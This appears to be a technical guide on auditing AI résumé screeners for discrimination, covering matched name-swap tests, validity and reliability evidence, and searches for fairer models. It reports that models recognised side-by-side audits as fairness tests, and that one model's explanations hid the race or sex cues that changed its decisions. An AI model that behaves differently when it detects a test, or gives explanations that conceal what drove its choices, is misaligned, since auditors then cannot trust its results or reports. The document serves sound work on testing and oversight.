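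A name can suggest social class or age as well as race, so testers need several names for each group. They also need pairs that differ in a real qualification, because a tool that gives everyone the same score would pass any test that only swaps names. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, built 210 résumés with known patterns of required and preferred qualifications, and had 15 experts check the job descriptions and the intended ranking of the candidates. This let them test both whether four language models detected a missing qualification and whether the models were unaffected by a name.

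Published research skips step 4 more often than any other. Most of the experiments below send text straight to a language model with a short instruction. They show how the model behaves, but a vendor's product also extracts text from résumés, adds its own instructions and applies a cut-off, and any of these could add or remove a disparity.

Step 5 is necessary because a language model can answer the same request differently when asked again, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Young and Matthews (2026) call this variation the noise floor in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They cite an experiment in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7 percent of repeated runs with identical instructions. If a hiring tool were that unstable, a name swap that changed 8 percent of decisions would be no evidence that the tool reacted to names.

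### McNemar's test

Pairs that receive the same decision contribute nothing to the difference between two groups. McNemar's test therefore uses only the discordant pairs, in which one copy advances and the other does not:

*χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)*

In a comparison of White and Black names, *b* is the number of pairs in which only the copy with the White name advances, and *c* is the number in which only the copy with the Black name does. If the name made no difference, *b* and *c* would be about equal, and a result above 3.84 would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time.

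Gao and colleagues tested 24,024 such pairs on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. The model made the same decision on both copies in 22,628 pairs. It advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443.

*χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186*

Chance is not a credible explanation for a result that large. The size of the gap, calculated separately, is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

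The model advanced about 92 percent of the White-named copies and 90 percent of the Black-named ones, an impact ratio of 0.98, which the four-fifths rule would not flag. But that rule concerns disparate impact, while a name swap tests for disparate treatment. The applications were otherwise the same, so differences in qualifications cannot explain the model's different answers.

Small tests can easily miss a gap of this size. Suppose a vendor runs 100 pairs and five are discordant, all in favor of White names. If both directions were equally likely, all five pairs would favor the same group one time in 16, so the p-value is 0.06 and the result is not significant. If 5 percent of pairs are discordant, a tester needs roughly 3,900 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point gap.

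McNemar's test also misses changes that cancel out between the two groups. Suppose 80 of 1,000 pairs are discordant, 40 in each direction. The statistic is close to zero whether the names changed those results or the system's output varies at random. Repeating identical requests helps separate these explanations. If 80 of 1,000 identical repeats also disagree, the names probably had no effect. If only 10 do, names are changing some people's results, although neither group loses overall.

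### Fourteen models and two kinds of name

Gao and colleagues drew 6,007 entry-level US job postings and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, excluding a few with missing information. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. Each model assessed one candidate at a time and output yes or no for a phone interview. For the comparison by sex, the researchers used 48,048 pairs in which the candidates had the same race. This table shows results for eight of the fourteen models. A plus sign means the model favored White or male names, and a minus sign means it favored Black or female names.

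| Model | Released | Gap by race (points) | Gap by sex (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
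| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

None of the thirteen later models significantly favored White names. Nine favored Black names, although two of those results lost significance after a correction for testing fourteen models. The other four showed no significant gap. Ten of the twelve later models tested by sex favored women. Because the four pairs for each posting are not independent, the researchers also analyzed the data with each posting as a single unit and reached the same conclusions.

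Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave well first reversed the old bias and then, in some cases, removed it. The evidence for a reversal is thin, because only one model in the panel dates from 2023. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), a matched test of eight models that also included GPT-3.5, found that they generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. The direction of the bias may therefore have depended on the task as well as the model's age. For a buyer, it matters more that models on sale at the same time differed by several points.

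A gap near zero can also hide many pairs in which the two candidates received different decisions. GPT-oss-120b, one of the four models without a significant racial gap, advanced only the White-named candidate in 1,382 pairs and only the Black-named one in 1,421, together almost 12 percent of all pairs. Gao and colleagues treated each model's answers as fixed and did not repeat identical requests, so their data cannot separate the effect of the names from random variation.

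### Salaries, names and descriptive wording

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a gap in men's favor. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymized résumés, one for each sex in six racial or ethnic groups. All versions of a résumé had the same work history, education and skills, but they differed in the name and title, the pronouns, a clause about affiliations and languages, and some descriptive wording. In one example, the woman is an "understanding" professional and "people manager," and the man is a "technical" professional and "technical lead."

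Five language models read every version in two assigned roles, a busy recruiter with no training in avoiding bias and a senior HR expert with training in fairness. Among other tasks, they estimated each candidate's salary. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was $756 to $2,715 higher for the male versions (0.98 to 2.82 percent of the women's average). Differences by race varied much more between models. In the recruiter role, 19 of 30 racial comparisons were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama.

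The male and female versions differed in several ways at once, so the researchers ran a second experiment on 300 of the résumés with four of the models. They combined male names, titles and pronouns with the wording from the female versions, and vice versa. The table shows how much each change raised the estimated salary in the recruiter role.

| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Wording from male versions | Both |
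|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

In the senior role, the name, title and pronouns had a significant effect only for Llama, where they added 1.99 percent. The wording from the male versions raised the estimate for all four models in both roles. A vendor that changed the name and the wording together could attribute a higher estimate to the candidate's sex when it was caused by writing "technical lead" instead of "people manager". But if women and men describe similar work differently, the effect of wording could produce a disparate impact among real applicants, and a test that changed only the name would miss it.

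Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini favored women for interviews, and Keita and colleagues found that it estimated higher salaries for men. Both findings can be right, because the studies used different tests. The first changed only the name and asked for a yes or no. In the second, the name, title and pronouns had no clear effect on GPT-4o-mini, so the men's advantage came from the wording. For the other three models, the name, title and pronouns did raise men's estimates in the recruiter role, which suggests that the question also affects the result. A model might recommend women for interviews and still repeat the pay gap in its training text. Neither study tested that explanation, but a vendor can avoid the problem by testing the output its product gives employers.

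### Summaries and ranked lists

Some products write a summary of each résumé for a recruiter or another model to read. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) generated 982,656 summaries with four models, using names typical of men and women in four racial groups. Each summary had three sentences of facts from the résumé and a fourth on how well the candidate fit the job. The factual sentences hardly changed with the name, and the fourth usually changed little, but in a small share of cases it changed a lot. In one application for a chief executive job, the summary mentioned "the ability to direct staff" when the name was an Asian woman's and "staff management" when it was a Black man's.

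Two models then scored candidates from 1 to 10. When they read the original résumés, some groups scored consistently higher than others. When they read only the fourth sentence of the summary, group averages were almost equal, but individual scores became less stable. The researchers measured this with a flip rate, the chance that two versions of an application with different names fall on opposite sides of a cut-off. If *k* of an application's eight versions reach the cut-off, the flip rate is:

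*flip rate = k × (8 − k) ÷ 28*

Eight versions form 28 pairs. If three of the eight reach the cut-off, the two outcomes differ in 15 pairs, a flip rate of 54 percent. With a cut-off of 6, replacing the full résumé with the fourth sentence alone raised the average flip rate from 2.9 to 10.2 percent for one scoring model and from 5.6 to 8.8 percent for the other. With the complete summary, both rates were 4.4 percent, so the facts offset much of the instability.

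An impact ratio would show no disparity here, because no group loses overall. Random variation also explains much of the instability. Of the cases where changing the name produced an unusually large change in the fourth sentence, between 72 and 88 percent also changed unusually often when the name stayed the same. Nghiem and colleagues suggest a cheap safeguard based on this, in which each application is run twice and a person reviews those whose output changes. The safeguard needs no information about race or sex, but it would miss applications whose output changes only when the name does.

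Applicant tracking systems, which store applications and rank them for recruiters, need a different comparison because a candidate's rank depends on the other applicants. Yashwant and colleagues wrote 100 base résumés for five jobs and made nine altered versions of each, with different combinations of sex, age, distance from work, languages and disability. They included unqualified candidates to catch systems that wrongly promote people with a particular identity as well as those that wrongly reject them. Scores and shortlists stayed within the researchers' limits for every version. Two other measures, of how far candidates moved in the ranking and of ranking quality, gave borderline results. One of these results was for the neutral version, which had no added cues.

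Those shortlist results could miss a penalty applied to a whole group, because the researchers ranked each type of altered résumé only against others altered in the same way. If the software had taken five points off every candidate with a disability, their order would have stayed the same and nobody would have lost a place on the shortlist. Only the separate comparison of scores would have revealed the penalty. A stricter test would insert one altered résumé into an otherwise unchanged pool, as happens when a real person applies.

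### Adding the employer's context

Models that treat names equally in a simple test may not do so with an employer's full instructions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real IT résumés and told them not to discriminate. With a simple description of the task, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for the open model Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favor of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

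Asking those three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the instructions said to accept only candidates in the top 10 percent. That test used an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Every gap favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men, by up to 12 points. Deleting phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference, so those phrases were probably not the cause.

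Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex. None of the model's explanations mentioned either, so a reviewer who read only the explanations would have seen no sign of bias.

These are 2025 models, and the direction of the gap may be different in newer ones. Even so, an employer that tells its screener to be highly selective needs a test that uses that instruction, because a vendor's result from a neutral prompt is weak evidence of how the screener will behave with it.

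### Different cues for the same group

Names are the most common cue, but swapping them tests only how a model reacts to names. Karvonen and Marks also ran a test that replaced names with membership in a college alumni network. Models given Meta's description favored candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college signals prestige as well as race, so this result alone is ambiguous. But the researchers had also used separate examples about race to identify a pattern of activity inside the models, and when they suppressed that pattern, the gap shrank considerably. This suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race.

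In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and the law. They signaled race through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or a direct statement, and measured how similarly these cues shifted the answers. The type of cue affected the answers more than the race it signaled. Black and White versions of the same type of cue had an average correlation of 0.98 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.66 for different types of cue signaling the same race.

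The choice of cue could even reverse the conclusion. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, it appeared to answer Black users more favorably with some cues and less favorably with others. The figures come from requests for advice, not job applications, so they do not carry over to hiring. They are still a good reason to report "no gap by name" or "no gap by college" instead of "no racial bias."

### Few tests of age

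Few tests examine age. Gao and colleagues and Keita and colleagues kept age the same within each comparison, and Karvonen and Marks did not study it. Yashwant and colleagues included older candidates, but every résumé with an "older" cue also differed from the neutral version in at least two other ways, so the results cannot isolate the effect of age. The résumé closest to the neutral version also changed the candidate's sex and added a disability.

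*Monocultural Biases* (2026) describes a more suitable design. To test ten open models, the researchers changed a profile's college graduation date to indicate someone under 35 or over 45, then compared the altered profile with the original. They ran each comparison ten times with the altered profile first and ten times with it second, so that any preference for the first profile would cancel out.

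The other evidence is indirect or conflicting. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether organizations benefit more from hiring younger or older workers, and nine leaned slightly toward older workers. However, agreeing with a general statement is very different from scoring a résumé. By contrast, a University of Melbourne researcher reports in Pursuit's *Over 45 and looking for a job?* finding that AI discriminates by age as well as by sex and race.

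Matched applications should also vary age and sex together, because a test that compares only all older with all younger candidates could miss a penalty confined to older women. BiasLab cites a finding that ChatGPT rated older male applicants as more qualified and presented women as younger and less experienced. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* describes related research in which people judged the women in online images to be younger than the men, especially in prestigious occupations.

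Age is harder to change than a name without changing anything else. Moving a graduation date from 2014 to 1996 leaves 18 unexplained years if the work history stays the same, and filling them with jobs gives the older candidate more experience. The tester can give both candidates the same recent jobs and a brief line saying that each has earlier experience in unrelated work, then change only the graduation date. The tester can also test the gap and the extra experience separately to see how much each affects the result.

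### The order of candidates and the form of the question

Roy and colleagues found that when models compared two résumés side by side, the order of the résumés significantly changed which one they chose, but there was little or no bias by name. Numerical scores also generally distinguished better from worse qualifications more reliably than pass-or-fail ratings.

A model's preference for the first candidate can look like discrimination. Suppose a model always picks the first of two equally good résumés, and a tester puts the White name first in 60 of 100 pairs. Black names win 40 times and White names 60, a selection-rate ratio of 0.67, although the model has ignored the names. *Beyond the Name* reports a more extreme ratio of 0.39 from 41,717 paired comparisons in which models had to choose a winner. The researchers traced this to the forced-choice format and the order of the résumés rather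 than genuine bias. Testers should allow ties and run every pair in both orders.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the form of the question changes whether a model is found to be biased. Earlier research on charitable aid had found that models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them together. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their main test in advance and sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For hiring, lending and medical triage, the models rated candidates from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates at once.

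The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons by race or sex was significant after correction, and switching between rating and ranking made no detectable difference. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average. On a standardized scale, this effect was about twice as large as the biggest demographic one, but the data were not precise enough to establish that list order mattered more than names.

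To find out how small a disparity the experiment could detect, the researchers also added disparities of known size to the triage rankings. They measured an added disparity of 0.50 places as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not reliably detect those of 0.10 or less. Any vendor that reports "no bias found" could add a check like this, because without one a buyer cannot tell whether the tool is fair or the test was too insensitive to detect bias.

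The instructions in this experiment were also minimal, with no company description and no demand for the top 10 percent. The results are good evidence that these five models treat names about equally in a plain test with 12 invented hiring profiles. They do not show whether the gaps Karvonen and Marks found with realistic instructions would appear in the newer models.

### When the model recognizes the test

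It would be odd for an employer to send four copies of one résumé under four different names. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the requests they had received earlier and asked what each was for. In open-ended answers, the models described 89 percent of these side-by-side comparisons as tests of fairness or bias. They did so just as often when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, and in both cases they ranked all four candidates equally every time.

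Such ties are weak evidence of fairness, since equal ranks are also the sensible answer for identical text. The researchers instead mixed candidates of different quality and rotated the names, so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. The models' responses then identified the request as a fairness test, unprompted, only 2 percent of the time. Submitting the copies separately, among ordinary applications, can also make a test of a complete product less obvious.

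### Wording, format, borderline candidates and versions

Rewording instructions without changing their meaning may have little effect. Vohra and Ravikiran tried two paraphrases each of their rating and ranking instructions for hiring, and none changed the racial gap. A mistake in how the test assigned names initially made one paraphrase seem to put Black candidates about a third of a point behind on the five-point scale. The Black and White names were on different résumés, which had averaged 2.96 and 3.39 respectively under the original wording. When the researchers compared the same résumés, the gap vanished.

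Instructions that change what the model should focus on can matter more. Keita and colleagues asked for a salary "based on the name only" while still supplying the full résumé, and the advantage for male versions was larger in eight of the ten combinations of model and role. This shows how strongly the models could react to a name if something emphasized it, although no sensible employer would write that instruction. Vendors should test the instructions they use and the edits that employers are likely to make.

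Résumé layout is a separate risk that tests on plain text cannot detect, because they skip the step of extracting text from the file. The same application can arrive as a PDF, a two-column design or a scan, and the software might lose a job title from one format but not another. A tester can submit one candidate's résumé in each format, then repeat the name swaps in each to check, for example, whether accented names cause extraction errors.

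Borderline candidates are the most informative. Suppose a tool takes two points off every woman's score and the cut-off is 70. The outcome differs only in pairs where the man scores 70 or 71. If 1,000 men's scores are spread evenly over 100 possible values, that is about 20 pairs. If the tester instead chooses 1,000 men with scores spread evenly from 65 to 74, it is about 200, but the flip rate no longer describes applicants in general. The tester should also compare the scores themselves, because the penalty lowers every woman's score, even when it changes no decision.

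A result also applies only to the model version tested. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's models went from favoring White names by 2.12 points to favoring Black names by 0.61 and then to no significant gap. Two Llama models released four months apart had racial gaps of 3.01 and 0.16 points. Settings can also affect the result. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned on step-by-step reasoning for two models, a small advantage for Black names in the ratings almost disappeared. A vendor should record the exact model, settings and instructions with every result.

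### Passing every name swap

A tool can treat both applications in every matched pair identically and still have a disparate impact. Suppose a résumé scorer ignores names but applies the penalty for long career gaps described earlier. Half of the applicants without a gap advance, but only 10 percent of those with one do. If a larger share of women than men have gaps, women will advance at a lower rate.

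| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced, no long gap | 450 of 900 | 300 of 600 |
| Advanced, long gap | 10 of 100 | 40 of 400 |
| All applicants | 460 of 1,000 (46%) | 340 of 1,000 (34%) |

The women's impact ratio is 0.74 and z is 5.5, so the tool fails both tests for disparate impact. But if the vendor changed the name, title and pronouns on all 2,000 applications, no decision would change, because each copy keeps the original's career gap. Both counts in McNemar's test would therefore be zero. The disparity comes from how often men and women have career gaps, and a matched test holds those gaps constant by design.

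The vendor could measure the penalty for a career gap by adding a gap to half of the copies and keeping everything else the same. Testing more names would not reveal it. The vendor would still need the employer's applicant records to learn how many women the penalty affects. If it affects many, the employer has to show that a career gap is related to how well a person would do the job.

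## Testing whether scores are job-related and whether a fairer method exists

The career-gap penalty in the last example produced an impact ratio of 0.74, but the employer can't decide from the ratio alone whether to drop the penalty. People with long gaps might do the job less well, or the gap might be irrelevant. Even if gaps predict performance a little, another model might find equally good employees without the penalty. After measuring a disparity, an assessor has to test whether the score predicts something the job needs, and whether another method would work as well with a smaller disparity. In a Title VII case, the employer uses the first point as a defense, and the applicant uses the second to reply.

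### What each kind of validity evidence requires

The Uniform Guidelines recognize content, criterion-related and construct evidence, and each requires a different study. For content evidence, the insurer would analyze the claims handler's job, list the important tasks and show that its test samples them. A test that has applicants assess a mock claim could qualify. A résumé score is harder to defend this way, because a résumé describes past work but isn't a sample of it.

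To gather criterion-related evidence, the insurer compares scores with later job performance. The best design is to score applicants, hire without looking at the scores, and check a year later whether high scorers closed more claims with fewer errors. Scoring current employees is quicker, but they differ from applicants in experience. The Guidelines also require the employer to document how it measured performance, the average and spread of the scores, and any statistical adjustments. The Office of Legal Counsel cites these requirements as examples of excessive detail.

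Construct evidence has two parts. If a vendor sells a game as a measure of attention for hiring claims handlers, the vendor has to show that the game measures attention and not, for example, familiarity with phones. Someone also has to show that more attentive claims handlers do better work.

Before anyone collects performance data, a vendor can run a cheaper check of whether the screener recognizes the qualifications in the job description. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote résumés that met exactly the required qualifications for 186 job postings. They then removed some of those qualifications or added preferred ones, so they knew which candidate in each pair was stronger. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, picked the stronger candidate 96 percent of the time, but many of the other eight models scored below 95 percent. The models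 also often picked a winner when two candidates were equally qualified.

When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, one model's average score fell from 72 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time it was asked for a yes-or-no decision. When asked to check qualifications one by one, the four models tested identified between 26 and 87 percent of the missing ones. A screener that fails this kind of test is hard to defend. Even if a screener can check a résumé against a list of requirements, the employer still needs evidence that those requirements matter for the job.

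### Why past hiring decisions are weak evidence

A vendor may report that its scores agree with recruiters' past decisions 90 percent of the time. Castleman and colleagues consider those decisions a poor standard for validity because the decisions can be wrong or biased. Pymetrics trained its models to detect resemblance to current employees, a standard with a similar weakness.

Performance records are better evidence, but they exist only for people the employer hired. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas discuss this *selective labels* problem in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) and add that some outcomes take years to appear.

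Missing outcomes can make a useful score look weak. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.50 with performance among all applicants, and the insurer hires the top 30 percent by score. Everyone it can study has a high score, so other differences between them matter more, and the correlation among the people it hired is only about 0.28. A standard formula corrects for this:

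*corrected correlation = r × U ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × U²)*

r is the correlation among the people hired, and U is the spread (standard deviation) of all applicants' scores divided by the spread of the scores of those hired. In this example U is 1.94, and the formula brings the correlation back to about 0.50.

The correction assumes that the insurer hired by score alone. If recruiters also hired a few low scorers who gave outstanding interviews, those people will probably do well, and the score will look less useful than it is. Interviews can also distort comparisons between groups. If recruiters demanded more of women in interviews, the women they hired may outperform men with the same scores, even if the score predicted performance equally well for all applicants. Hiring some people regardless of their scores avoids both problems, though few employers will want to do it on a large scale.

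### Whether scores predict equally well for each group

With performance data for enough men and women, an assessor can fit one equation to everyone:

*performance = a + b × score + c × woman + d × (score × woman)*

"Woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. If d differs from zero, the same increase in score goes with a larger increase in performance for one sex than for the other. If d is zero but c is not, men and women with the same score tend to perform differently.

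Suppose the assessor measures performance in claims closed per week and finds that a is 20, b is 0.2, c is 3 and d is zero. A man who scores 70 closes 34 claims on average, and a woman who scores 70 closes 37. A woman who scores 55 closes 34, as many as a man who scores 70. A cut-off of 70 therefore rejects women with scores from 55 to 69 who would do at least as well as some of the men it advances. Calculating the correlation between score and performance separately for each sex could miss this, because the two correlations can be identical.

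The insurer can't solve the problem by giving women a lower cut-off, because a 1991 amendment to Title VII prohibits employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Instead, the vendor has to find out what the score is missing about women and change the model for all applicants.

This test requires a fair measure of performance and many people in each group.

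When there are no performance data, a rougher test is possible with pairs of invented candidates, one stronger than the other. Castleman and colleagues propose assigning the stronger candidate to one group and the weaker to another, then swapping the groups. If a model failed to pick the stronger candidate in 10 percent of pairs when the weaker one was a man, but in only 3 percent when the weaker one was a woman, it would be overrating men.

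### Reliability comes first

A score cannot predict performance well if it changes for reasons that have nothing to do with the applicant. Reliability is the correlation between two measurements of the same people, and it limits how well a score can predict anything:

*highest possible correlation with performance = √reliability*

If a tool's scores have a reliability of 0.90, their correlation with job performance can be as high as 0.95, but with a reliability of 0.25 it can be no higher than 0.50. High reliability does not show that scores are job-related, because a tool that ranked applicants alphabetically would be perfectly consistent but useless for predicting job performance.

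*An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) tested two commercial tools, Crystal and Humantic AI, that inferred personality traits from résumés and online profiles. The researchers bought subscriptions and ran the audit from November 2020 to September 2021, without the vendors' cooperation. They recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects and used the tools to score different versions of the students' materials. They adopted a standard from psychological testing that a test used for decisions about individuals should have a reliability of at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95. The table gives the range of correlations across the traits each tool measured.

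| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the same résumé | 0.82–0.92 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Résumé replaced by LinkedIn profile | 0.23–0.53 | As low as 0.09 |
| LinkedIn link added to résumé | Not tested | 0.08–0.69 |
| Same résumé scored a month later | Identical | 0.96–1.00 |
| Same person's LinkedIn profile 7–10 months later | 0.53–0.87 | 0.23–0.77 |

Some of the change in the last row could be real, because people edit their profiles. That can't explain the differences between file formats. For two people, Crystal's score for "steadiness" rose from about 30 to about 60 when they submitted a PDF instead of plain text, and for two others it fell by about half.

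Humantic AI's results with links arose because the software permanently connected an email address to a LinkedIn link when a résumé contained both. When the researchers then submitted a document containing only the email address, it received the same personality scores. Some of the Humantic AI comparisons are also harder to interpret because they involved scores produced four months apart.

The audit is strong evidence that employers should not have relied on either tool at the time, especially since both vendors let employers compare candidates scored from different sources. It covered a narrow group of students and did not examine hiring decisions. It is also five years old, so both products may have changed since.

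Newer research on language-model screeners finds similar problems. *Fairness Is Not Enough* had AI models rate the same résumés three times. Agreement between the ratings was at least 0.90 for three models, between 0.75 and 0.90 for most of the others, and poor for two. The researchers call the middle range good, but it falls short of the standard for decisions about individuals. Several models ranked the résumés more consistently than they scored them, so a fixed cut-off may produce less stable decisions than a ranked list.

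Replacing a model can change results more than rerunning the same one. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three OpenAI models gave different final judgments on 39 percent of résumés, partly because one gave higher scores. A validity study of one model is therefore weak evidence that its successor's scores are valid.

Rewriting a résumé without changing the qualifications can also change the outcome. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, created 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each résumé in five ways, including a wordier version, one polished by AI and one with errors typical of text extraction. Six small open models scored each résumé separately. Depending on the model, rewriting changed which of two candidates scored higher in 28.5 to 45.6 percent of comparisons. These figures include changes to or from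 a tie, and about a fifth of the comparisons were between equally qualified candidates, which means many of the changes did not put a weaker candidate ahead. Larger commercial models may do better.

The most accurate model in that experiment ranked the stronger candidate higher in 78 percent of pairs, but rewriting changed 30 percent of its comparisons. Rewriting changed only 4 to 5 percent of the comparisons made by simple keyword matching, but that method ranked the stronger candidate higher less than half the time. A buyer needs both figures for each tool, because a vendor could truthfully advertise only the better one.

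### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Once a vendor has a reliable score with some validity, it can look for a version with a smaller disparity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) explains why one often exists. Two models can make the same number of mistakes but about different people, so they can be equally accurate and still have different selection rates by group. Developers call this *model multiplicity*.

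1. Choose the measure of performance and the largest acceptable loss before comparing models.
2. Vary the features, the label, the type of model and its settings. For a language-model screener, vary the instructions and the underlying model too.
3. Test each version on people it was not trained on, advancing the same number each time.
4. Plot predictive accuracy against the impact ratio.
5. Test the chosen version on a third set of people, and record why the others lost.
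6. Try other cut-offs, bearing in mind that a lower one gives recruiters more applications to read.

A cut-off score does not carry over from one model to another. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off that best matched each language model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100.

Suppose the insurer has first-year records for 1,000 men and 1,000 women it hired before it used any scoring tool. Its vendor runs four models on their old applications, and each model advances the top 800. "Good" means the person met the insurer's standard for speed and errors.

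| Model | Good handlers among the 800 | Men advanced | Women advanced | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: current model | 640 (80.0%) | 470 | 330 | 0.70 |
| B: A without career gaps | 636 (79.5%) | 430 | 370 | 0.86 |
| C: A trained on managers' ratings | 612 (76.5%) | 440 | 360 | 0.82 |
| D: license and skills test only | 584 (73.0%) | 405 | 395 | 0.98 |

C scores lower than B on both measures, so the vendor can discard it. Among A, B and D, improving one measure means giving up some of the other. Moving from A to B loses four good handlers, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and raises the ratio by 0.16. Moving from B to D loses another 52 and raises the ratio by only 0.12.

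Model B is the most defensible choice. It finds almost as many good handlers as A, which shows that career gaps added little to the predictions. An insurer that kept A would have to explain why four handlers in 800 justified the larger disparity. D's loss is large enough that an applicant would struggle to argue that it serves the insurer equally well. Before adopting B, the insurer should check its results by race and age, since a change that helps women could hurt another group.

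Step 5 matters because a model may have the smallest disparity in one data set partly by chance. Laufer and colleagues tested a simple search on two public data sets about income and credit. They retrained a model 100 times on random samples of the data, picked the version with the smallest gap in selection rates, and tested it on new people. For one type of model on the income data, the chosen version's gap was 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average for all 100, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. For another type, the gap was 1.7 points smaller, but accuracy fell. On the smaller credit data set, which had little disparity to begin with, the search produced no reliable improvement.

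They also show that the usual trade-off between accuracy and equal selection rates applies only to very accurate models. Suppose 250 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women are qualified, and accuracy is the share of qualified people who advance minus the share of unqualified people who do. A perfect model would advance only the 450 qualified people, with an impact ratio of 0.80. The most accurate way to equalize the rates is to advance 50 unqualified women as well, or 9 percent of the 550 unqualified applicants, which lowers accuracy from 1 to 0.91. A tool that advances 80 percent of qualified and 20 percent of unqualified applicants has an accuracy of only 0.60, so a selection with equal rates and at least the same accuracy must exist. Finding a model that makes such a selection for future applicants is much harder, because nobody knows in advance who is qualified.

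### How far a vendor must search

Black and colleagues argue that companies should have to make a reasonable search for a fairer alternative before using a model that has a disparate impact. Applicants rarely have the data or skills to do this search, while developers already compare many versions of a model and could add a measure of disparity with little extra work. What counts as reasonable would depend on the company's resources, good industry practice and the size of the disparity, and the company would have to record why it stopped searching.

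The main example is Upstart, an online lender that agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor tried different combinations of features and settings and found several alternatives with smaller racial disparities. But the work took almost two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

The example gives employers a good practical reason to search early for alternatives, but the legal argument is weaker, because the applicant must demonstrate the alternative at the third step of a Title VII case. Black and colleagues reply that under the Guidelines, employers should look for alternatives as part of a validity study, and that in 2006 a federal appeals court still treated alternatives as part of the employer's burden. The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines, so federal enforcers are unlikely to require employers to search for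 alternatives in the near future.

Laufer and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the earlier paper, support searching for fairer models but warn against judging a vendor in hindsight. Suppose a vendor has two models that look identical in testing and picks one at random. If the other would have had a smaller disparity among the people who later applied, an applicant could present it as the alternative the vendor should have chosen. An applicant could even build a model flexible enough to fit the existing records perfectly, though it would fail on anyone new. Laufer and colleagues propose comparing how each model could reasonably have been expected to perform on future applicants. Data from before deployment would show whether the vendor had acted badly, and later data could still help decide which model to use next.

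An honest vendor will sometimes reject a model that would have been fairer, so the rejection is not necessarily evidence of bad faith. In the income experiment, the model that the search selected had the smallest disparity on new data between 30 and 73 percent of the time, depending on the method.

Limited data also make it hard to prove that no fairer alternative exists. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a statistical test for whether one does, using a strict definition that requires an alternative to be at least as accurate for both groups.

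### How much accuracy an employer may have to give up

The law does not set a number for how effective an alternative must be. Congress tied the meaning of an alternative practice to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the salmon cannery decision, but the law was unclear then too. Some courts have since required an alternative to be "equally effective," while the EEOC's 2023 guidance suggested "comparably effective." The Office of Legal Counsel requires equal effectiveness and would defer to the employer where that effectiveness is reasonably debatable. On that view, the four handlers might be enough for the insurer to keep model A.

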